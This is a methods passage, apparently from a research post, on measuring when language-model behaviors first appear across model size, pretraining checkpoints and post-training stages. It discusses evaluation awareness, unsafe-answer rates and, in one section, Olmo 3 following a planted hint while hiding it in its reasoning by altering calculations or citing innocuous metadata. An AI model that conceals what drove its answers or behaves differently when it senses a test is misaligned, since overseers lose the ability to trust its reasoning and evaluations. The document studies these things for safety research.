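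A behavior that appears in Qwen3 at 32B but not at 14B may therefore have begun with reinforcement learning rather than with the increase in size. A behavior in the 0.6B model, in turn, may have started in a much larger one. In Heidari and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3's outputs mentioned being tested about equally often at 8B and 32B. We would expect this if the 8B model had learned the behavior from a larger Qwen model, but two figures aren't enough to establish that it did.

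### When the teacher lacks the behavior

Distillation can make a behavior seem to begin at a certain model size when the difference actually comes from how the models were trained. Suppose a developer trains 4B and 12B assistants on example responses, 7 percent of which contain a remark about being tested. To save money, the developer distills the 1B assistant from an older model that makes the remark in only 0.2 percent of its responses.

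| | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released assistants | 0.3% | 7% | 9% |
| Base models after identical fine-tuning | 6% | 7% | 8% |

With a threshold of 5 percent, the released models have an onset at 4B. The 1B model had learned to match a teacher that almost never made the remark, so it would have stayed near 0.2 percent even if it could recognize every test. The onset therefore doesn't show that recognizing a test takes more than a billion parameters.

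The second row shows the results of fine-tuning each of the three base models on the examples the developer used for the larger assistants. The 1B model now exceeds the threshold, which rules out size as the barrier. As a further check, the researcher could distill the 4B base model from the old teacher. If its rate fell to around 0.2 percent, that would confirm that the teacher caused the original gap.

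If the 1B model had stayed at 0.3 percent after the same fine-tuning, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be its size, less pretraining text, or distillation during pretraining.

### Missing base models, safety training and undisclosed data

This check requires base models, and developers don't always release them. Qwen3 32B has no public base model, although its developers report benchmark scores for one. Qwen3 32B is also the only standard size that went through the full post-training process.

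Safety training also differs between families. Google's policies for Gemma 3 cover hate speech, dangerous instructions and, more unusually, medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google DeepMind filtered the pretraining data for harmful material, then trained the assistants to follow the policies. The medical policy can explain at most part of why Gemma was harder to misalign with bad medical advice, because Gemma's misalignment rates were also lower after training on sports and finance. Nobody has tested the link directly. Wang and colleagues' results show that emergent misalignment can occur without safety training, but not whether safety training makes it less common.

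Researchers also can't search the training data of these families. If one model refuses a request and another doesn't, nobody outside the company can check whether their training data contained similar requests. Even the developers can be unsure whether the data contains benchmark questions. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* warns that some risk of contamination remains after attempts to remove them.

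### Gemma 4 and the meaning of size

Google's newest family, Gemma 4, makes comparisons by size even harder. Its five models have four architectures, according to Google. The two smallest are designed for phones and browsers, and Google counts only their "effective" parameters. The 12B model takes in images and sound without the separate encoders that other models use. The 31B model is conventional, and the 26B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

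The 26B Gemma 4 model uses 3.8 billion parameters at a time, according to Kili Technology, a company that sells training data services, so it could be plotted on a size axis at either 26B or 3.8B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists scores on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, of 88.3 percent for the 26B model, 89.2 percent for the 31B model, and 42.5 percent for the model with 4.5 billion effective parameters. Measured by parameters in use, the 26B model would be smaller than the 4.5B model, yet it scored more than twice as high.

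Kili Technology also reports that Google published no training token count for any size of Gemma 4, the first time it has withheld this for a Gemma family. Researchers could see that the Gemma 3 models had trained on different amounts of data, but they can't tell whether the same is true of Gemma 4. Google does offer both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can still test the models before and after post-training.

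### Separating size from the recipe

Comparing base models removes differences in post-training. Qwen3 suits this because it has public base models at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B, a 23-fold range, and all of them went through the same three pretraining stages. The models still differ in other ways, because the developers chose a learning rate and batch size for each one, and the three smallest use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, while the larger ones don't. Gemma 3's base models are less useful because distillation began during pretraining. Base models also can't be used to measure how often an assistant does something unprompted, since they haven't yet been trained as assistants.

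Applying the same fine-tuning to every size addresses this, and it extends equal task training from abilities to tendencies. It is important to start from the base models. Turner and colleagues gave all their models the same harmful datasets, but they started from assistants that had already received different training. Identical data can still have unequal effects, because a learning rate that suits a 1B model may be too high for a 32B model. It helps to repeat the sweep with a few learning rates and check that every model has learned the training examples about equally well.

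When researchers have to use the models as released, they should look at each family separately. Suppose a behavior occurs in 4 and 3 percent of responses from one family's 1B and 3B models, in 8 and 7 percent from another's 7B and 14B, and in 12 and 11 percent from a third's 32B and 70B. The rate falls with size within every family, but it appears to triple when all six models are plotted together, only because the families differ. Separate analysis would show the decline, but it needs at least three or four sizes per family to show the shape of a trend.

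Finding the same trend in several families makes a size effect more credible, though less than it might seem. If size had no effect and each family's trend were equally likely to go up or down, three families would all trend upward one time in eight. The families also aren't fully independent. If several developers distill their small models and train only their largest ones with reinforcement learning, the same false onset can appear in each family.

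Researchers can also compare models by measured capability instead of size. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for about 100 public models and reduced each model's results to a few capability scores that captured most of the variation. They found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into higher capability scores, but the scores predict performance on other tasks in a similar way across families. Loss would be a simpler measure, but as Manek notes, its values aren't comparable between families that split text into tokens differently.

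Comparing models by capability can show differences that comparing them by size misses. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists two versions of Qwen3 4B. Without extended reasoning, the older version scored 19.1 percent on the 2025 AIME and the newer one scored 47.4 percent, while the original 8B model scored 20.9 percent. A size axis would place both 4B models at the same point, but a capability axis would place the newer one well above the 8B model. If a behavior appeared in the newer 4B model but not in the 8B model, capability would explain it better than size.

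The capability score has to come from tests unrelated to the behavior. Even then, a model that has practiced the benchmark format will look more capable than it is, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for MMLU. The score also doesn't measure what a developer trained a model to avoid. Gemma 3 12B reached 10 percent misalignment only after three passes through the data, while Qwen 14B reached 36 percent after one. A gap that large could remain even between models with the same benchmark scores.

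## Sweeping training tokens with pretraining checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single training run can show the order in which a model acquired its abilities, which finished models of different sizes can't. Suppose a 12B model can find a fact in a passage and also follows a hint planted in one, while a 1B model does neither. Comparing the two doesn't show which came first in the 12B model. If its checkpoints show that it could find facts from 40 billion tokens onward but followed hints only from 90 billion, it had the prerequisite well before the behavior appeared. Its failure to follow hints before 40 billion tokens isn't evidence about its tendency to follow them, because it couldn't yet find facts in a passage.

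Checkpoints from one run share an architecture, a random seed and a source of data, so they differ in fewer ways than two models of different sizes. But the learning rate changes between checkpoints along with the amount of text, and late in training the kind of text often changes too.

### Whether different models learn in the same order

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked ten models during pretraining on 91 small tasks with clear correct answers. Fifty-three test one skill, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine skills, such as asking for the French translation of an English word, spelled backwards. The models were three sizes of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 7B, four sizes of Pythia, and two 7B models from the LLM360 group, Amber and Crystal, which trained on very different mixtures of ordinary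 text and code.

The researchers sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens, or from the whole 300-billion-token run for Pythia. In the main comparison, a task's onset was the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80 percent. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to letters and words, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic came after those.

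To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by onset in each model and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over the 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Model size seems to affect the order at least as much as model family does. The order for OLMo 2 1B was closer to that for Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which another group trained on different text, than to that for OLMo 2 13B (0.72).

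Some of this agreement may come from the method. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, so the rankings of two small models that fail at the same hard tasks will match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. The choice of threshold affects the agreement even more. When Liu and colleagues defined onset as reaching 50 or 80 percent of a model's own best score on a task, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They point out that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score early without being able to do the task.

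That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but fixed thresholds have their own bias. Suppose a model improves steadily on two tasks over 100 billion tokens, reaching 100 percent on one and 85 percent on the other. It crosses 80 percent at 80 billion tokens on the first task and at about 94 billion on the second, even though it learned both over the same period. If the same tasks are hard for every model, their onsets will be late in every model, so some of the agreement between models will reflect how hard the tasks are rather than when the models learned them.

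Liu and colleagues also expected a model to learn a combined task no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the model learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task takes a whole phrase as input, while the combined versions take single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

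They could also predict when a model would learn a combined task without testing the model on that task during training. For each task, they recorded the model's average internal activations while it answered correctly, then estimated a new task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activations. These estimates explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so knowing when a model learned the parts of a behavior is a poor guide to when it will combine them.

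### The same phases on different timetables

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for a common order in a more basic behavior, the probabilities that models assign to individual words. They analyzed 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each run separately. The models included transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and small models with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

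For each checkpoint, a linear regression predicted the model's log-probabilities for tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from its training data. The regression's inputs were how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text, and how close it is in meaning to its context.

Every model family went through the same three phases. First, the models' predictions came to depend strongly on how common a word is. Then the influence of word frequency fell while the influence of the previous four words grew. Finally, both leveled off. At the peak of the first phase, the three inputs explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half.

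The timing was much less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one entered them first. The families also differed when timing was measured in tokens. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step and the other families' models about 0.5 million, yet the others generally entered each phase in fewer steps, after less than a quarter as much text. An onset at 5 billion tokens in one family is therefore weak evidence of when the same onset will occur in another.

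Michaelov and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word may itself make models go through these phases. This may not hold for behaviors that depend on rare material. Every model learns which words are common, but whether and when it sees text about safety tests depends on its training data.

### Loss as the axis

If models go through the same changes at different token counts, a researcher can try comparing their checkpoints by a measure of progress instead, usually loss or perplexity.

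Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, made an early case for this using Meta's OPT models. The models came in six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and were all trained on the same text. Xia and colleagues tested checkpoints of each size on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. Larger models did better at the same number of training tokens, while smaller ones, except the 125M model, did better at the same training compute. But when the researchers plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped.

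They also looked at six tasks on which large models had seemed to improve suddenly. Average accuracy on these rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1 per token). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* later claimed more broadly that an ability begins at a particular loss, regardless of a model's size or amount of training text. If that were generally true, researchers could use the onset in a small model to predict the onset in a large one.

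Xia and colleagues found an exception among their own models. They generated text by favoring words that were likely under the 125M model but not under the 30B model. Early in training, all the models assigned this text increasing probability. The larger models later assigned it less, but the 125M model did not. Models with the same overall loss can therefore differ in the text they are likely to generate. Xia and colleagues also caution that loss may be a worse guide when models are trained on different data, and that they tested only multiple-choice tasks.

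The relationship between perplexity and performance can be weak on longer answers, even within one training run. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 7,000 practical goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The model writes the steps, and a judge model checks whether any mistake would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For each of five Olmo training runs, Chang and colleagues ranked nine checkpoints by benchmark score and by perplexity on a correct set of steps. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for OLMo 2 1B, only 0.23 for OLMo 2 32B, and between 0.48 and 0.87 for the other three runs. With nine checkpoints, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

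A model's loss can also fall because it has memorized the text. Chang and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on 10 billion more tokens, repeating some web pages up to ten times, and then tested it on procedures taken from those pages. Perplexity was 1.4 for pages the model had seen ten times and 10.4 for pages it hadn't seen. Its test scores for the same two groups were 16.5 percent and 14.0 percent.

### Checkpoints from an unfinished schedule

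The main objection to using checkpoints this way is that most of them come from the middle of a learning-rate schedule. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *EvoLM*. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens during a 160-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned all four on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, along with general benchmark scores from before fine-tuning.

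| Model | General benchmarks | MATH Level 1 | MATH Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, complete schedule | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20B tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40B tokens, complete schedule | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40B tokens, mid-run checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The gap on the general benchmarks is about a third of a percentage point, small enough to ignore for most purposes. But after fine-tuning, the 40B checkpoint solved only about half as many Level 1 problems as the model with a complete schedule. If onset is defined as reaching 15 percent on Level 1, it occurs at or before 20 billion tokens in the complete runs, while the checkpoints are still below that threshold at 40 billion.

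The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. With one attempt per problem, all the models scored below 4 percent, too low for a useful comparison. But the complete runs did better on every measure.

The gap comes from the learning rate. A high rate lets the model improve quickly, but it also lets the most recent batches pull the parameters away from values that would suit the training text as a whole. As the rate falls, each batch moves the parameters less, so they settle and loss usually drops. On a schedule like Pythia's, the rate is still at 97 percent of its peak after an eighth of the run and 87 percent after a quarter, so the parameters have barely begun to settle at either checkpoint.

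If a developer wants to know when a behavior appeared in a particular run, the mid-run checkpoint is the right one to test, because it is the model that existed at that time. If they want to know how much text a model needs before it shows the behavior, checkpoints will tend to overestimate the amount. A behavior that first appears after 280 of Pythia's 300 billion tokens might need that much text, or it might need the low learning rate near the end of the run.

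Comparing Pythia sizes at the same step is safer because every size is at the same point in its training schedule. Comparing them at equal compute lacks this advantage, since it matches a small model that has finished its schedule with a large one that hasn't.

### Finishing the schedule from each checkpoint

The cleanest solution is to train a separate model for each amount of text, as Qi and colleagues did. They released more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, each trained on a complete schedule. These models show an onset that mid-run checkpoints could easily have blurred. After further training on math text and then fine-tuning, the 4B model pretrained on 80 billion tokens solved 13.2 percent of math problems, and the one pretrained on 160 billion solved 26.4 percent. A problem counted as solved if the most common of 16 answers was correct. The 1B model scored about 14 percent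 in both cases and only 16.1 percent after 320 billion tokens. With a threshold of 20 percent, the 4B model's onset is between 80 and 160 billion tokens, and the 1B model has none.

If each separate run trains on twice as much text as the one before, all the runs together use only about twice as many tokens as the longest run alone. For example, runs of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens use 620 billion in total. That is still far too much training for most outside researchers who want to study a model the size of Olmo 3.

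Starting a short decay run from each released checkpoint takes less compute. The researcher continues training on the same kind of text while lowering the learning rate to its usual final value, then tests the resulting model. If each decay run is a tenth as long as the training before it, the runs from 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens add only 30 billion tokens in total. Having the optimizer's saved state as well as the parameters helps, because restarting without it can temporarily disturb the model.

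Each decay run also trains the model on more text, which could itself produce the behavior. To control for this, the researcher can compare a decay run from 40 to 44 billion tokens with the original run's checkpoint nearest 44 billion, which was trained on about the same amount of text at a high learning rate. If only the decayed model shows the behavior, the learning rate made the difference.

The right decay length is hard to know in advance. You can check a choice by training a single complete run to one of the shorter token counts and seeing whether the decayed checkpoint matches it.

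When even short runs take too much compute, a researcher can average the parameters of several neighboring checkpoints to reduce the effect of recent batches. The onset will be less precise because the average covers a stretch of training. If the onset moves far after averaging, the original series was probably unreliable for estimating how much text the behavior needs.

### What a checkpoint can be trained to do

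Even after its learning rate has fallen, a checkpoint may be capable of more than it shows when prompted. Researchers can fine-tune early checkpoints to test for this, but Snell and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose a way to test whether a model already had a capacity before it was adapted. They train two kinds of small adapter on the same examples. LoRA can change the model's activations differently for each input, while a shift adapter adds the same learned vector to a layer's activations for every input, with one vector per layer. The shift adapter can't respond to the input itself, so if two inputs get different answers, the original model must have computed the difference. If a shift adapter produces the right behavior on inputs outside its training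 data, they conclude that the model already had the capacity.

They used this test on 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, five of them from the main part of pretraining. In one experiment, they trained the model to write in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them, but the shift adapter managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41 and had caught up with LoRA. In Pythia 12B, LoRA also succeeded at earlier checkpoints than the shift adapter.

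By 9 billion tokens, the model may already have learned to write in these scripts and needed only a push to use them, or LoRA may have taught it. Gröger and colleagues favor the second explanation. They reduced each trained LoRA to its average effect, which is the same for every input. This average produced none of the writing systems at 9 billion tokens and 37 to 40 of them at 105 billion. By their test, the capacity formed between those two checkpoints. A researcher who used only LoRA would have placed it at 9 billion tokens or earlier.

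Other abilities appear at different points in training. At 9 billion tokens, the shift adapter already raised accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 57 to 86 percent. Until 105 billion tokens, even the adapted models did no better on science questions than always giving the most common answer.

A shift adapter's success in this test doesn't prove that everything came from pretraining, because the adapter can store some new information. Gröger and colleagues taught one about 200 entries of an arbitrary lookup table. If the adapter fails, the model might still have had knowledge that only an input-dependent change could bring out.

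Training the same adapter on a randomly initialized checkpoint, such as Pythia's step 0, is a useful extra control. If the behavior appears there too, it must have come from the adapter's training data. If it doesn't, pretraining contributed something, but that contribution could be a general ability to learn from examples rather than the behavior itself.

The gains from more extensive post-training can also depend on how far pretraining has progressed. Chang and colleagues applied the same SFT and then the same reinforcement learning to successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. SFT raised the score for practical instructions by 3.4 to 5.4 points, with no large difference between early and late checkpoints. Reinforcement learning then added 3.6 points for the checkpoint a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points for the final one. They argue that the gains can't come mainly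 from learning the format of the test, because an early checkpoint could have learned that too.

That argument is reasonable, but the early checkpoints were also further from the end of their learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues found that such checkpoints do worse after fine-tuning, so the unfinished schedule may account for part of the difference. Decaying the learning rate for each checkpoint before post-training would show how much of the difference the schedule explains.

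The judge's accuracy also seems to vary between models. It approved about 20 percent of the procedures that people had marked as failures. If it did that for every model, every model would score at least about 20 percent, but Olmo 3 7B scored between 14 and 17 percent in the experiment with repeated web pages. The judge was probably stricter or more accurate with that model's answers, although the human-labeled examples may also have been unusual.

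### Behavior that begins in midtraining

A token sweep that ends with the last ordinary pretraining checkpoint misses anything that begins in midtraining. Qi and colleagues took a 1B model pretrained on 160 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, mostly about math. They then fine-tuned versions with and without this midtraining on the same 100,000 examples. The version without midtraining scored 6 percent on a corrected version of the GSM8K math problems, and the version with it scored 21 percent.

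With a threshold of 10 percent, the fine-tuned model shows the ability only if it went through the extra stage. A researcher who tested only the original pretrained model and the final fine-tuned one would probably have credited fine-tuning with the ability. The extra stage also affected reinforcement learning. A model that skipped the math text did worse on some measures after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone.

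For assistant behaviors, the kind of training text matters most. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions and written-out reasoning, so its base model has already seen many examples of how an assistant responds. If that base model answers a question directly, works through a problem before answering, or even remarks that it is being tested, it may have learned to do so in midtraining rather than from ordinary web pages. This is easy to miss because Pythia models are also called base models, though they had no such stage.

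Skipping checkpoints can also distort an onset in post-training. Suppose 1 percent of responses show a behavior at the last pretraining checkpoint, 6 percent after midtraining and 8 percent after SFT. With a threshold of 5 percent, the onset is in midtraining. A researcher who skipped the midtrained model would place it at SFT, and one who started from that model might conclude that ordinary pretraining was enough to produce the behavior.

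To locate such an onset, a researcher should use the same prompts to test the last pretraining checkpoint, several midtraining checkpoints and the finished base model. The prompts should not rely on a chat format that the model first sees in midtraining.

Developers usually lower the learning rate during midtraining, so the learning rate and the text change together. To separate their effects, the researcher can continue from the last pretraining checkpoint with ordinary pretraining text, using the same learning rates and number of tokens as in midtraining. If the behavior also appears in this run, the instructions and reasoning traces weren't necessary for it. The run can be short. Chang and colleagues used 10 billion tokens for their midtraining experiments. Training a 7B model on that many tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Pythia 1.4B.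 A run that short could still miss a behavior that takes the full 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining to appear.

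## Which post-training stage a behavior appears in

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can completely change how a model responds to a prompt. To find which stage introduces a behavior, a researcher tests the finished base model and the last checkpoint of each later stage. These checkpoints must come from one lineage, in which each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The difference between two neighboring checkpoints is then the change made during one stage. Covering SFT, DPO and RLVR takes four checkpoints.

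The prompts, sampling settings and judge have to stay the same for every checkpoint. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) show how much sampling settings can matter. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave unsafe answers to between 3.0 and 4.1 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench at temperatures up to 1.0, but to 8.3 percent at 1.3. That increase is larger than any difference they found on this benchmark between the model's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.

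Changing the judge between stages can also mislead researchers. Heidari and colleagues scored Olmo 3 Think's reasoning for remarks about being tested, using a strict rubric and a more permissive one with a 100-point scale. In about 95 percent of the cases where the two disagreed, the permissive rubric had given a high score to reasoning about the model's role or task that never mentioned a test. A researcher who switched rubrics between two stages could easily mistake such reasoning for a new behavior.

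The prompt format is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because post-trained models are meant to be prompted with a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's) and base models aren't. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced what small Pythia and OLMo 2 models write about themselves. In OLMo 2, SFT made speaking as an AI the default, and preference optimization then suppressed affirmative answers about having a mind. But without the chat template, the post-trained models largely went back to writing like base models. Removing the template had a larger effect than any rewording of the questions. Comparing a base model without a template to an SFT model with one therefore changes both the training and the prompt format. Testing the later checkpoints with and without the template shows how much of the difference comes from the template.

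### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 32B

In their study of remarks about being tested, Bharadwaj and Kirk used the same 444 harmful requests at every stage and collected eight responses to each. They took 100 requests from each of four benchmarks (Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA) and 44 from AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers misuse of models that act as agents.

The model rarely made the remark at the end of pretraining, at a rate of about 1.2 percent. The remark was common throughout SFT, though slightly less so as that stage went on. The rate fell at DPO on every benchmark, then rose during RLVR by about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress. The model made the remark least often on Fortress, where requests come with realistic context.

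Bharadwaj and Kirk estimate that each point in their SFT and RLVR sweeps is statistically equivalent to about 200 independent responses. At a rate of 15 percent, the standard error is then about 2.5 percentage points. A small difference between neighboring checkpoints could therefore be noise, but a sharp drop on all five benchmarks is unlikely to be.

They also compared how often the model refused with and without the remark, using responses to the same Fortress question because some questions elicit both the remark and refusals. The model refused somewhat more often when it made the remark. This difference grew unevenly during RLVR and had no clear trend during SFT. How often a model makes the remark and how much its refusals change when it does are separate behaviors, so each needs to be measured separately across checkpoints.

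### A jump before post-training

The remark became more common before SFT, although these results seem to place its onset at SFT. A reader of the post noticed that the released base model, from which SFT starts, already made the remark in about 15 percent of responses. The last pretraining checkpoint made it in about 1 percent, and midtraining and long-context extension come between the two. A reader then had an AI model run the same test on checkpoints from both stages, and reported that the long-context data accounted for most of the increase.

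With a threshold of 5 percent, this result would move the onset from SFT to long-context extension. But the evidence is informal, and the 15 percent may be specific to harmful requests or to the reasoning format that Bharadwaj and Kirk borrowed from the finished model. The long-context data is public, so a researcher could search it for passages in which someone wonders whether they are being tested.

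The gap between the two figures is more than tenfold, which seems too large to come from counting different sets of responses. At the last pretraining checkpoint, 68 percent of responses followed the reasoning format, so counting all responses instead of only those would change the rate by a factor of about 1.5.

A change of judge alone could also have produced a jump. A reader found a note in the project's files listing one model as the judge for the pretraining checkpoints, another for the base model and a third for the post-training checkpoints. The reply was that the note came from an older report, and that GPT-5 mini had judged every stage in the published results.

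The sweep also has no checkpoints between the base model and step 1,000 of SFT. The cbai-eval-awareness checkpoints from the first 100 steps could show whether the rate starts to climb almost immediately.

### Why DPO might reduce the remark

The training data explains the increase at SFT well, since 21 percent of the example responses to safety prompts contained the remark. The drop at DPO is harder to explain from the data, because the remark was more common in the preferred responses (8 percent) than in the rejected ones (1.6 percent). Bharadwaj and Kirk attribute the drop to the many preferred responses without the remark.

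Comments under the post object that DPO doesn't work this way. SFT pulls a model toward the rate in its examples, but DPO depends on the difference between preferred and rejected responses. For one pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response)).

The gain is the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model before DPO. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

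Now suppose that responses differ only in whether they contain the remark, and that the two responses in a pair are independent. The odds of the remark are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The average loss is lowest when

new odds = old odds × (odds in preferred responses / odds in rejected responses)^(1/β).

If the remark appears in 8 percent of preferred responses and 1.6 percent of rejected ones, the ratio in parentheses is about 5.3. With β equal to 1, a model that made the remark 20 percent of the time before DPO would make it 57 percent of the time afterward. In this simplified setting, DPO makes the remark more common whenever it appears more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, even if it is rare in both.

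Real responses differ in many other ways, and DPO acts on whole responses. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so the pairs probably also differ in length, coherence and accuracy. If Olmo tends to make the remark in long, hesitant reasoning, and DPO discourages that style, the remark could become rarer as a side effect. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two gains, so training can lower the probability of both responses and make the model more likely to write something unlike either.

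More checkpoints would help narrow this down. Only one DPO checkpoint is public, so the release doesn't show whether the drop was gradual or abrupt. Bharadwaj and Kirk are trying to reproduce the stage with intermediate checkpoints. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) took this approach with a different behavior, compliance with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distractor, and found that it grew gradually during DPO. For RLVR, there isn't even a dataset of responses to examine, because Olmo's attempts during that stage are not public.

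### Following a hint and concealing it

Dhoot's experiment with planted hints, in which an exam question's metadata contains a wrong answer, covers the same four stages. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) explain more fully how they chose the questions in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They started with questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, then kept the 100 that were hardest for the post-trained checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, for 2,000 responses per checkpoint.

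The follow rate is the share of responses that give the planted answer. The concealment rate is the share of those responses whose reasoning never acknowledges the hint.

| Checkpoint | Follow rate | Concealment among followers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 10% | Highest of the four |
| SFT | Nearly twice as high, the peak | 43%, the lowest |
| DPO | Slightly lower than SFT | Over 50% |
| Final (RLVR) | Lowest of the four | About the same as DPO |

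The largest change in the table is the drop in concealment from the base model to SFT, and it is mostly a formatting artifact. In about 85 percent of the responses counted as concealing, the base model produced very long text, often repeating the question, and never discussed the metadata. In another 9 percent it gave its answer before its reasoning, and in 6 percent it gave no reasoning. The metric counts all of these responses as concealment because they don't mention the hint, but almost none of them contain reasoning that could have hidden it.

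The base model also had a different prompt, written as a document of worked solutions with three examples. Dhoot and colleagues therefore treat its result as weak evidence. SFT seems to have added readable reasoning, which a model needs before it can acknowledge a hint.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is more informative. In about half of the SFT responses that Dhoot examined, the model worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata gave a different one, and then switched to it. After DPO, it often changed a number or dropped a minus sign partway through a calculation, or reinterpreted the question, so that the planted answer seemed to follow. After RLVR, it tended to cite a less incriminating part of the metadata, such as the question's stated success rate. These descriptions rely partly on another AI model, Claude, which sorted the transcripts.

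Reasoning before answering reduced net hint-following by 8 to 13 percentage points at three of the four checkpoints, compared with answering immediately. At the DPO checkpoint, net hint-following was 2 points higher with reasoning, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The increase in concealment could still be partly an artifact of the metric, because its denominator, the number of responses that follow the hint, changes between stages. Suppose that 18 percent of SFT responses follow the hint and 43 percent of those conceal it. Then 7.7 percent of all responses follow it secretly and 10.3 percent follow it openly. If DPO removed a quarter of the open cases and none of the secret ones, the concealment rate would rise to 50 percent even though no more responses hid the hint. Reporting secret following as a share of all responses would reveal this. The transcripts suggest that the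 kind of reasoning did change, but the concealment rate alone can't establish that.

A smaller test used 60 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with ten responses to each. Hint-following again peaked at SFT and concealment again rose at DPO, though these results are less certain.

### Unsafe answers at twelve checkpoints

Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, covering the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and five RL-Zero models. They collected one response to each of 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, both sets of harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own judge assessed whether the response fulfilled the request.

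| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled (second judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

DPO increased the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and under both judges. For Instruct, the increase on SORRY-Bench was only about ten responses out of 436, but on AILuminate it was 4.1 points, roughly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. RLVR was less consistent, lowering the unsafe rate in both branches on SORRY-Bench, but on AILuminate lowering it for Think and leaving it roughly unchanged for Instruct.

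The rate changes in the same direction at DPO with the second judge, but that judge's rates are much higher. Instruct SFT would be well below a 10 percent threshold with the first judge and above it with the second.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* also found an increase at DPO in Olmo 3. On a group of roleplay prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3 percent after SFT to 70.0 percent after DPO. These rates are far higher than those in the table because the prompts came from a cluster the method had already linked to the behavior.

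Latif and colleagues caution against attributing the gap between Think and Instruct to reasoning training, because the two branches also differ in their data and objectives. The test conditions also differed, since the Think models could write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models up to 1,024, while the base model had no chat template.

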